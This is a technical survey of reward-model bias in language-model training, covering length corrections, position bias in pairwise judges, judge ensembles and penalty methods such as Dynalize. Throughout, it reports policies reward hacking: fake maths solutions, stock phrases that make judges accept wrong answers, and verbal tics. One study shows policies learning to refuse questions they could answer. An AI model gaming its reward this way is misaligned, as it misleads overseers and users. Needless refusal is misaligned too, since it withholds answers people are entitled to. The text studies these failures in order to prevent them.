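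Most of these differences in win rate are small, and the win rate still depends partly on length. Yuan and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by asking for answers of different lengths. The re-test also used the same calibration setting for every reward model, whereas Huang and colleagues allow tuning. Huang and colleagues' own DPO experiments showed clear gains. Because the re-test tracked no trait besides length, we can't tell from it whether the failures were overcorrection or substitution.

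### What published methods measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works. In five of them, real quality fell in at least one setting, though for the two corrections above the evidence comes from the re-test. Another twelve showed better quality but lacked the other measurements. The remaining 13 either didn't isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality or didn't measure it.

In one of the failures, Singhal and colleagues balanced their preference data by length. On one dataset, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. This suggests that the model had relied heavily on length to score those answers.

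ODIN, the reward model with separate heads for quality and length, is among the twelve more promising works, but later attempts to reproduce its benefit have been less successful. A policy that Bu and colleagues trained with their own version of ODIN won 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 31%. They compared the policies at the same training step, whereas the original ODIN evaluation compared policies with similar answer lengths. Kim and colleagues obtained a length-controlled win rate of 12.2% with ODIN and 19.0% without it. Their ODIN policy also did worse than its own starting point, so that training run may have failed.

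FiMi-RM fits a curved relation between length and score. In the GRPO experiments from the version of the paper published in 2026, the win rate rose and answers became shorter in every setting tested, but the experiments did not measure other unwanted traits.

None of the 30 works measured confidence in the trained policy's answers. This is a serious gap for length corrections in particular. To close it, Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers of a correction:

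- run best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run with the corrected judge, and measure real quality with a judge that doesn't share the training reward's specification
- measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers
- repeat the test with two starting policies from different model families
- report the standard deviation of the judge's scores before and after the correction
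- try several correction strengths if quality doesn't improve.

Their own training experiment follows only part of this advice. It measures quality and all three traits in the trained policies, but it uses only one small starting policy, one reward model, one set of prompts and two penalty strengths, and it doesn't report the spread of the scores. The experiment shows that harmful substitution can happen in ordinary training, but not how common it is.

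A developer can show only that no substitution occurred among the traits measured, because no list covers every trait a policy could learn. Lamparth and colleagues point to an audit of the same Skywork reward model by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, who rewrote answers to change one trait while keeping the length the same. The reward model favoured ten traits that a stronger judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation from a named official. A policy could have learned any of these without affecting the measurements of length, confidence or sycophancy.

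### Evidence from other experiments

Miao and colleagues used the same kind of length penalty with three larger policies and a different reward model. GPT-4's ratings of the policies still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal. This could mean that one bias replaced another, but Miao and colleagues only gave examples of the refusals and didn't check whether a policy trained without the penalty refused less often, so the penalty may not have caused them. Lyu and colleagues' experiments give stronger evidence that blocking one loophole can lead a policy to exploit another, though their judges checked mathematics answers and the exploits were fake solutions.

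Removing one bias can also reduce another. Beigi and colleagues trained policies to exploit either a reward model's preference for length or its preference for flattery, and each policy became worse on both. If long answers are also the flattering ones, a length penalty should reduce flattery. But Lamparth and colleagues found the opposite association in 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty would favour flattery in answers like these. Whether removing one bias reduces or increases another therefore depends on which traits occur together in a particular policy's answers, as the covariance formula implies.

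Correcting several biases at once leaves fewer for the policy to exploit. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a method that finds the neurons in a reward model that respond to five superficial features and replaces their activity with its median value. Policies trained with DPO on the corrected preferences became more truthful, and the method avoided the benchmark losses that earlier corrections had caused. Good benchmark scores can still hide a change that affects only some kinds of answers, as the TriviaQA and MMLU results show.

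Another approach is to keep looking for new flaws during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write counselling replies and, separately, short stories. When they used only a reward model, its scores kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic".

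Their method, Dynalize, adds penalties as such habits appear. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers along with their scores and looks for undesirable behaviours that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the current list, and each match lowers the answer's score by 0.5 points. The code removes a penalty once none of the sampled answers triggers it.

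The reward model gave the Dynalize policies lower scores late in training, but the outside benchmarks rated them higher:

| Average late in training | Reward model alone | Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model's score | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Counselling, outside benchmark | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Stories, reward model's score | 12.19 | 10.93 |
| Stories, outside benchmark | 56.0 | 60.8 |

Dynalize also beat the best checkpoint from training with the reward model alone, so stopping that training early would not have been as good.

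In the counselling run, Dynalize added 20 penalties to its list over 200 steps. Many of the same unwanted behaviours also appeared without any penalties, so each penalty did not necessarily cause the next behaviour. Replies from the policy trained on the reward model alone showed more than four of the listed behaviours on average, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. These counts cover only behaviours that Dynalize had already found, and the same model enforced the penalties and counted the behaviours.

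Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the behaviours that Dynalize had discovered. A policy trained on the new version still learned to exploit it, and adding Dynalize again improved the results.

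## Does judging each pair in both orders keep position bias out?

A pairwise judge with position bias favors whichever answer comes first or, with some judges, second. The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice, with A before B and then B before A, and combine the verdicts.

Suppose a judge would prefer answer A 55% of the time if order had no effect, but putting an answer first raises its win rate by 10 percentage points. A then wins 65% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, and averaging the two gives 55%, the rate without position bias. Swapping also cancels the bias when position alone decides the verdict, but the result can't show which answer is better. A judge that always picks the first answer chooses A 100% of the time when A comes first and 0% when it comes second, so the average is 50% whatever the answers contain.

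Many judges only name a winner. Averaging the two orders then gives A a score of 1 if it wins both, 0 if it loses both, and 0.5 if the verdict changes, so an inconsistent pair counts as a tie. Developers who collect pairs for DPO can drop the inconsistent ones instead.

Averaging the two orders is exact only if the judge has room to add the full bonus. If A deserves 95% and the bonus for first place is 10 points, A gets 85% in second place but can't get more than 100% in first, so the average is at most 92.5%. Swapping then understates a clear preference but doesn't reverse it.

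### Random order turns the bias into noise

A policy can control how long its answers are but not the order in which the judge sees them. If the code picks that order at random, an answer's position is uncorrelated with any trait of its text. The bonus for coming first then adds noise, which weakens learning but doesn't push the policy towards any trait. Random order gives each answer the same average reward as judging both orders, with half as many judge calls.

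Judging each pair in both orders removes the noise that random order adds, which can be large. Suppose GRPO compares each answer in a group with the same reference answer, and the answers' true win rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. Random order adds or subtracts 10 points, which raises the total standard deviation to √(5² + 10²), or about 11.2. GRPO then divides by 11.2 instead of 5, so real differences in quality have only about 45% of the effect on the update that they would have without the noise.

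Order matters most when two answers are close in quality, as Pan and colleagues note in their survey. A policy's answers to a prompt may become more alike during training, and order would then decide more of the verdicts. If the answers in a group are equally good, random order alone determines their advantages, which wastes training steps but doesn't teach the policy a consistent habit.

### When the policy's answer always has the same place

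Code that compares every answer with a reference may always show the reference first. This is harmless under GRPO if the judge gives probabilities and its bonus for the first position is constant, because every answer in the group loses the same 10 points and subtracting the group's mean cancels the loss.

Position bias matters more when the judge only names a winner. Suppose the reference deserves 5 points, four answers from the policy deserve 3.4, 4.4, 5.4 and 6.4, and the judge adds 1 point to whichever comes first. If the reference comes first, only the 6.4 answer wins. If it comes second, every answer except the 3.4 one wins. Averaging the two orders gives rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The 4.4 and 5.4 answers get the same reward, even though one is better, because both are within a point of the reference and so the order decides whether they win.

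Always putting a policy's answers in the same position can also reward a trait if the size of the position bonus depends on the text. For example, a phrase such as "unlike the answer above" might help an answer only when it comes second. A policy whose answers always came second could learn to use the phrase. Randomizing or swapping the order would halve the phrase's average reward but wouldn't remove it.

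Showing pairs in a fixed order can also make test results misleading. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator trained on pairs in random order but tested with the preferred reply always first. Its accuracy seemed to reach 95.2% after two passes through the training data. Swapping the replies reduced accuracy to 19.2%, because the evaluator had largely learned to prefer the first reply.

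### How often order changes the verdict

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several judges with the answers in their original order and again with every pair swapped. On a test of instruction following, the reward model RRM-7B was 29.6% accurate in one order and 75.8% accurate in the other, so an evaluation in a single order could have made it look either useless or fairly good. With randomly mixed orders, its accuracy was 51.0%, close to chance.

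A judge can be about equally accurate in both orders and still be inconsistent, because its errors can fall on different pairs. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right on 54.7% of pairs in one order and 54.1% in the other. But it changed its verdict between orders on 44.1% of the pairs and was right in both orders on only 30.2%.

Verdicts that change when the order is swapped don't always come from a preference for one position. A judge that can't tell which answer is better may guess differently each time. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot answers containing advertisements, measures inconsistency and position preference separately. In one condition, GPT-5.4 gave inconsistent overall verdicts on 13% of pairs and Grok-4.1 on 18%. After a statistical adjustment, most of the judges showed a clear overall preference for one position,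 but GPT-5.4 did not. Newer judges can therefore still be inconsistent without a measurable average bias.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared 11 judges in *J4R* and found that they were less consistent on harder tasks, especially those that required reasoning. The researchers interpret this as the judges guessing. If so, swapping the order mainly identifies pairs the judge can't decide.

### Training a judge to ignore order

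A simple approach is to include both orders of each pair in the judge's training data. Whitehouse and colleagues tested this with 22,000 synthetic pairs in which the better answer was known. They also tried a consistency reward, which gives the judge 1 point only if it picks the better answer in both orders. The table shows the results on two benchmarks, in per cent:

| Judge | Verdict changes, PPE | Right in both orders, PPE | Verdict changes, JudgeBench | Right in both orders, JudgeBench |
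|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 44.1 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 32.3 |
| 8B, one random order | 36.7 | 38.3 | 32.9 | 36.6 |
| 8B, both orders | 36.8 | 39.1 | 27.7 | 42.0 |
| 8B, consistency reward | 28.7 | 43.9 | 26.0 | 45.4 |
| 70B, both orders | 21.9 | 61.2 | 20.6 | 60.0 |

Adding the second order barely changed consistency on PPE, the larger benchmark, while the consistency reward improved it on both benchmarks. Even the 70-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict on more than a fifth of the pairs when the order was swapped.

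J4R suggests why training a judge on both orders can do so little to reduce position bias. If a judge always picks the first answer, its verdicts on a pair are all right in one order and all wrong in the other. Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders as separate prompts, so every verdict in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the judge learns nothing from the pairs on which its bias is strongest.

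Xu, Zhou and colleagues' method, EIS-GRPO, samples 16 verdicts in each order and sums two advantages for each verdict. One compares the verdict with all 32, and the other compares it only with the 16 in the same order. For the judge that always picks the first answer, the same-order advantage is still zero. But the mean and standard deviation over all 32 are both 0.5, so correct verdicts get +1 and wrong ones get −1, which gives the judge a training signal to change.

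They started from an existing seven-billion-parameter judge and compared the method with ordinary GRPO on the same 10,000 or so pairs. On JudgeBench, ordinary GRPO raised the share of consistent verdicts from 68.9% to 73.4% when the correct answer came first in half of the pairs, and to 77.7% when training included both orders and took twice as long. EIS-GRPO raised it to 81.1%. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 49.1% to 52.0%, 51.7% and 56.9%, respectively. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, but EIS-GRPO also did best on a second benchmark of 1,483. Both parts of the advantage were necessary, since comparing with all 32 verdicts gave almost no improvement by itself. Outside reasoning tasks, the training lowered the judge's score on a test of helpfulness and safety from 83.3 to 77.8.

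Another option is to penalise inconsistency directly. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, trained a judge to estimate the probability that one answer beats another. To the usual loss for wrong predictions they added

ζ × (probability that A wins when first − probability that A wins when second)²

averaged over the training pairs. They set ζ to only 0.1 to leave some difference between the orders. A judge that always answered 50% would have no inconsistency penalty at all, so the term is useful only alongside the loss for wrong predictions. The trained judge was right on 68.3% and 68.4% of pairs in the two orders on familiar data, and on 69.5% after averaging. On unfamiliar data, averaging gave 74.4%, the same as the better order alone.

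Jia, Yang and colleagues (*Writing-Zero*, 2025) instead weight the judge's training by the position bias they measure in each batch. If the judge prefers the first answer in 60% of comparisons, correct verdicts for the first answer get a weight of 0.8 and those for the second get 1.2. They initially fine-tuned the judge on example judgements from Claude-3.5-Sonnet, which scored the first answer higher about 60% of the time. They kept only pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders, but the fine-tuned judge then favoured the second answer. Reinforcement learning brought its average preference for the first answer close to 50% even without the weights, and the weights reduced the variation between batches.

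### Scoring one answer at a time

A pointwise judge sees only one answer at a time, so there is no order to swap, but it can give both answers in a pair the same score. Whitehouse and colleagues trained such judges on the same pairs, rewarding them when the better answer got the higher score. The 8B version gave tied scores on 9.4% of PPE pairs and 8.0% of JudgeBench pairs, and the 70B version on 13.7% and 16.6%.

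These tie rates are lower than the pairwise judges' rates of changed verdicts, but that doesn't make the pointwise judges more accurate. On PPE, the 8B pointwise judge was right on 53.8% of pairs, and the pairwise judge with the consistency reward was right in both orders on 43.9%. If a tie or a changed verdict counts as half right, as it does when code averages the verdicts, the scores become 58.5% and 58.3%. The pointwise judge decides more pairs but also gets more wrong. Among the 70B judges, the pairwise judge scores slightly higher on both benchmarks by the same calculation.

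The order of criteria in a rubric can also bias pointwise judges. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that changing this order changed which answer ranked first. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least average bias, this happened on 21% to 38% of prompts. The criteria could be shuffled, much as answers are. If the code draws a new order for each prompt and uses it for every answer in the group, no single order can favour the same kind of answer throughout training.

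### Swapping and other changes to the prompt

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared ways to reduce bias in five general-purpose judges from 2024 and 2025 without retraining them. One was to swap the answers and call an inconsistent pair a tie. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the benchmark's labels:

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, swapped | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, swapped |
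|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 73.4 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 80.0 | 78.5 |

The tie rule explains much of the contrast. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so extra ties often matched their labels. In LLMBar one answer is always clearly better, so every tie counts as an error. A tie does less damage in training than in this table because it favors neither answer, whereas a wrong verdict reinforces the worse one.

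Order changed many verdicts on MT-Bench, since swapping raised the share of ties by between 8 and 17 percentage points. Soumik calls position bias negligible in these judges because none favoured either position by more than 4 percentage points when both answers were identical. That test doesn't rule out order effects between similar answers, because a judge can recognise identical answers and declare a tie.

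Better instructions can make the second call more useful. When Soumik combined swapping with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose to 69.5%, and 12% of its verdicts were ties, compared with 33% for swapping alone. Step-by-step reasoning with each pair judged in only one order raised its agreement to 65.2% on MT-Bench and 87.0% on LLMBar, with half as many calls as swapping.

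Swapping the order has little effect on a judge's biases about wording and layout, because these stay the same in either position. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers formatted with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content, and swapping barely changed this preference.

### Swapping during policy training

Several developers use both orders when they train a policy. Xu, Liu and colleagues' judge compares each answer with a reference answer, which the policy writes by always choosing the most likely next word. The reward is 1 if the answer wins in both orders, 0.5 if it wins in one, and 0 if it loses in both. GRPO with this judge raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on instruction following and chat from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 with another judge.

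Xu, Zuo and colleagues average the probabilities from both orders, so an answer identical to the reference gets exactly 0.5. Their 70-billion-parameter policy scored 52.3 on internal tests, compared with 50.9 for one trained with a conventional reward model. The judges in both studies also differed in ways other than swapping, so the results don't show that swapping caused the improvements.

No known experiment trains the same policy with the same judge both with and without swapping, so the case for swapping in training rests on the arithmetic and on tests of judges. A useful experiment would compare a fixed order, a random order and both orders, and give the random-order run as many judge calls as the run with both. Developers could then see whether it is better to use the second call on the same pair or on another answer.

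Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls. With 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, comparing each answer with a reference takes 256 calls in one order and 512 in both. Over 300 steps, that is 76,800 or 153,600 calls. Comparing all eight answers with each other takes 28 calls per prompt in one order and 56 in both. With these all-pairs comparisons, the code can balance the order without extra calls by putting each answer first in three or four of its seven comparisons. A constant 10-point bonus for first place then changes an answer's average win rate by only about 1.4 points.

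## Do several judges catch errors that one judge misses?

Judging a pair in both orders corrects only position bias. A second judge may not share the first one's other errors, so some developers train a policy on the combined scores of several judges (an ensemble). This helps less when the judges are often wrong about the same answers.

### Shared errors and separate errors

Write each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Suppose that the errors of K judges all have variance s², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. Each error then has a part that all the judges share, with variance ρs², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)s². Averaging the scores shrinks only the second part, so the mean score has an error variance of

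ρs² + (1 − ρ)s² / K

When the correlation between judges' errors, ρ, is 0.5, five judges reduce the error variance to 0.6 of a single judge's, and 100 judges reduce it to 0.505. Adding more judges can't bring it below 0.5. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) expresses this as an effective number of independent judges, K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ), where K is the actual number of judges. At ρ = 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under two.

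Disagreement between the judges reveals only the separate part. The average squared distance of their scores from the mean score is (1 − ρ)s²(K − 1)/K, provided that no judge is generally harsher than the others. Compare two ensembles of five judges, with s² = 1:

| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the mean | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The judges in the second ensemble disagree with each other a quarter as much as those in the first, but their mean score has more than twice the error variance. A developer who assumed that agreement meant reliability would therefore choose the worse ensemble.

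Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can measure the shared error. If five judges all score long answers 0.5 points higher, the long answers may be 0.5 points better, or all five judges may be wrong by 0.5 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so evidence from outside the ensemble is needed to distinguish the two.

A single stronger judge is an imperfect standard for measuring the errors that the five judges share. When it underrates an answer by chance, all five seem to have overrated it, so its noise looks like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab suggest measuring the judges' errors against two outside standards whose mistakes are unrelated, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge. The covariance between the two sets of measured errors then excludes the noise in either standard.

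Shared errors matter more when a policy searches harder for high scores. Afrin and Shihab show that when best-of-N selects the highest-scoring of N answers, the ensemble overrates that answer by at most √(2v ln N) on average, where v is the error variance of the mean score. This limit assumes that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, and it leaves out errors common to every answer to a prompt. With N = 64, the limit is 2.9 points for one judge with s² = 1, 2.6 for the ensemble with mostly shared errors, and 1.7 for the ensemble with mostly separate errors.

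The covariance formula for gentle training similarly implies that a single trait's drift under the mean score is the average of the drifts the judges would cause individually. If one of five judges wrongly rewards confidence and the others are neutral, averaging cuts the drift to a fifth of what that judge would cause alone. If all five reward confidence equally, averaging does not reduce the drift. Even a fifth of a bias can matter, because GRPO can magnify small differences in score.

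### Ways to combine the scores

The simplest way to combine the judges' scores is to take their mean. The median limits the effect of a single extreme score, and the minimum uses only the lowest score. A disagreement penalty takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance or standard deviation.

Suppose five judges give one answer scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and another answer 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0. Both have a mean of 2.0, but the rules treat them very differently:

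| Rule | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Median | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Minimum | −2.0 | 1.9 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Mean minus the standard deviation | −0.2 | 1.9 |

The first answer's squared distances from the mean are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16. They add up to 20, and dividing by K − 1 = 4 gives a variance of 5. (Some researchers divide by K instead, which gives 4 and a penalised score of 0.)

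The penalty keeps the policy from learning to repeat a fault that only the fifth judge caught, but it discourages a good answer if the fifth judge is wrong. The second answer loses almost nothing under any rule, even if all five judges have overrated it.

Penalties for disagreement assume that the expected error in the reward is bounded by a function that rises with disagreement, as Singha (2026) states explicitly in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. Discounting rewards according to disagreement reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple grid worlds. Singha also tested the method on simulated robots, but not on language models. The assumption fails when judges share an error, because disagreement can then be close to zero while the error is large.

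### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive three of these rules from one formula. They treat the judges' scores as equally likely values of the true reward, then imagine an adversary who shifts probability toward the low scores. The adversary wants the expected reward to be as low as possible but pays β times the KL divergence from equal weights. The adversary's best choice is to weight each score rᵢ in proportion to exp(−rᵢ/β). Adding the expected reward under these weights to the adversary's cost gives the ensemble's reward:

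reward = −β · ln(average of exp(−rᵢ/β))

When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to move the weights, and the reward is the mean. When β is close to zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the reward is the minimum. In between, the reward is approximately

mean − variance / (2β)

which is the variance penalty. The approximation is exact if the possible rewards follow a bell curve. Subtracting half the variance corresponds to β = 1. For the scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, the formula and the approximation give:

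| β | Full formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.75 |
| 1 | −0.42 | −0.50 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −8.00 |

At β = 1, the adversary already puts 97% of the weight on the dissenting judge. At β = 0.25, the variance penalty produces a reward of −8, although the lowest judge score is −2. No weighted average of the five scores could be that low, so a strong variance penalty can be more pessimistic than taking the minimum.

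Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the disagreement penalty as for the KL penalty that restrains the policy, so it needs no separate tuning, though they note that the two values can differ. They also use a Bayesian argument without an adversary to derive a mirror-image formula in which uncertainty raises the reward. Probability theory alone therefore doesn't require penalising disagreement, which is a choice made to guard against reward hacking.

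A few judges give a poor estimate of the variance. If the scores are independent draws from a bell curve, the relative error of the estimated variance is about √(2/(K − 1)), or 71% for five judges. Reducing it to 10% would take about 200 judges. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because the terms it leaves out are even harder to estimate. But if the same five reward models score answers throughout training, these estimation errors are fixed for any given text, so a policy could learn to write answers on which the five happen to agree.

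### Two early experiments with different conclusions

Researchers tested these rules before anyone connected them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a seven-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on the labels. In one version they flipped 25% of the labels, because people often disagree about which answer is better. The five reward models in each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the random seed for the new output layer and the order of the examples.

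In best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. Reward hacking occurred when the ensembles used the mean score and the labels were noisy, but not when they used the minimum score or a variance penalty.

Reinforcement learning with PPO was a harder test. Using the judges' minimum score or a variance penalty reduced reward hacking, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered performance a lot. With noisy labels, the variance between the judges' scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on the mean, but rose by only about 20% under the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean had found answers that only some of the judges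 overrated. Ensembles of four and five judges did about equally well, and better than ensembles of three.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied more varied ensembles and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for every task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant and writing factually accurate summaries.

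The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but they disagreed more on the policy's answers. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries or assistant replies, they chose different ones more than half the time. Their rankings also diverged further as reinforcement learning went on.

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared ensembles of five. For best-of-N on Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, they measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy, using the mean score for the ensembles:

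| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

In reinforcement learning, too, ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds. The rule for combining the scores mattered less, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. The minimum and the median require extra care because Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one reward model could score every answer to a prompt 5 points higher than another model does. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that keeps the scores for each pair of answers centred near zero.

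Several habits spread despite the ensembles. The share of assistant replies in list form rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50% after training. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these habits, so there was no disagreement to penalise. The researchers suggest that training moves answers far from the preference data, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

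Both papers found that ensembles beat single reward models. They differ on whether ensembles can eliminate reward hacking, probably because they defined true quality differently. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the gold model both labelled the training data and graded the policies. If it overrated lists, the smaller reward models would learn to do the same, and the grades would count the extra lists as an improvement. The experiments could therefore reveal only errors that came from the flipped labels and the limits of the small reward models, and some of these differ from one seed to the next.

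Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for the Reddit and assistant tasks and counted the policies' habits directly. They found more reward hacking from reinforcement learning when the grader was Google's PaLM 2, which had never seen the preference data, than when it was a model trained on the same preferences. They also trained policies close to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty, which gave the policies more time to exploit errors the judges shared than they would have had partway through a run.

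### Ensembles of different models

Later experiments used language models from different developers, which should share fewer errors than copies of one model. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. A judge received each solution without the correct answer and answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes".

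With the policy acting as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost matching a run with a verifier. When the researchers trained it for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write that its answer was the only logical conclusion and to repeat that answer many times.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four judges: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy again learned phrases that led most of the judges to accept wrong solutions.

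A lenient combination rule doesn't explain this collapse. Averaging logarithms gives a low probability from one judge more influence than averaging probabilities does. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, while the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of 0.29. The policy therefore had a strong incentive to get a high probability from all four judges.

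Yue and Vance (2026) found in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* that an ensemble can also pass on its judges' shared doubt about correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer earned 0 and "I don't know" earned 0.5. The judges, open models from five developers, estimated the probability that an answer was right.

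At the default threshold of 0.5, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that most of the policies hardly learned to say "I don't know". The researchers therefore also tested stricter thresholds. At the strictest, the judges accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers and rejected many correct ones about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The 750 training questions included only 12 of this kind that the policy could answer, but the policies learned to refuse almost the whole category.

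The table gives the share of former-state capitals that the policies knew before training and refused afterwards. None of these test questions appeared in training:

| Source of the reward | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Each of four judges alone, strict | 53–82% | 89–98% |
| Majority of five judges, strict | 85% | 95% |
| Answer key with random rejections | 19% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 alone | 0% | 0% |

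The majority vote did not help, because the judges mostly rejected the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer on PopQA, the dataset behind these results, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The majority of five rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers. The row with random rejections shows that strictness alone causes some refusals, but far fewer.

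Yue and Vance confirmed that these few verdicts were the cause. They copied one judge's rejections and changed only its verdicts on the 12 answers. Llama refused 31% of the questions about former-state capitals when they accepted all 12 answers and 97% when they rejected all 12. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", policies trained with the four strict judges still gave the right answer to at least 90% of the questions they had refused.

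Sonnet used the default threshold, so it wasn't compared with the smaller judges at equal strictness. The smaller judges needed a stricter threshold because they accepted too many wrong answers, and Sonnet didn't. On new PopQA questions, the Llama policy trained with Sonnet alone scored 84.2 out of 100 under the same point system, compared with 67.6 for the policy trained with the majority vote of five similar judges and 80.7 for the untrained model.

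### Which errors a vote can catch

A vote can remove a lot of error if the judges' mistakes are independent. Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 20% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 20% of right ones. The last column shows how much of the reward gap between right and wrong answers remains:

| Rule | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 20% | 60% |
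| Two judges, both must accept | 4% | 36% | 60% |
| Majority of five | 6% | 6% | 88% |
| Majority of five, identical errors | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Requiring both judges to accept an answer makes false acceptances much rarer, but it also rejects more correct answers, and the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers doesn't grow. The requirement can still be worthwhile, because a policy can exploit false acceptances. But the experiments on former-state capitals show that false rejections can also do lasting damage if they are concentrated on one kind of question.

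Judges differ in some of the wrong answers they accept. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 patterns of fake solutions. Several judges accepted many of them, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted essentially one and xVerify almost none. An ensemble that requires unanimity can't accept a pattern more often than its strictest member does, so adding xVerify would block nearly all of these fake solutions. xVerify alone would do about as well on these patterns. An ensemble is more useful when each judge catches errors that the others miss.

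Requiring unanimity can also delay exploitation without preventing it. In the earlier example, a judge accepted a pattern 60% of the time, with onset predicted around step 89. If three such judges made independent errors, all three would accept the pattern 22% of the time, and the same formula would predict onset around step 250, but if they accept it on the same problems, the predicted onset stays around step 89. In either case, the pattern spreads only if the ensemble accepts it more often than the policy's other answers.

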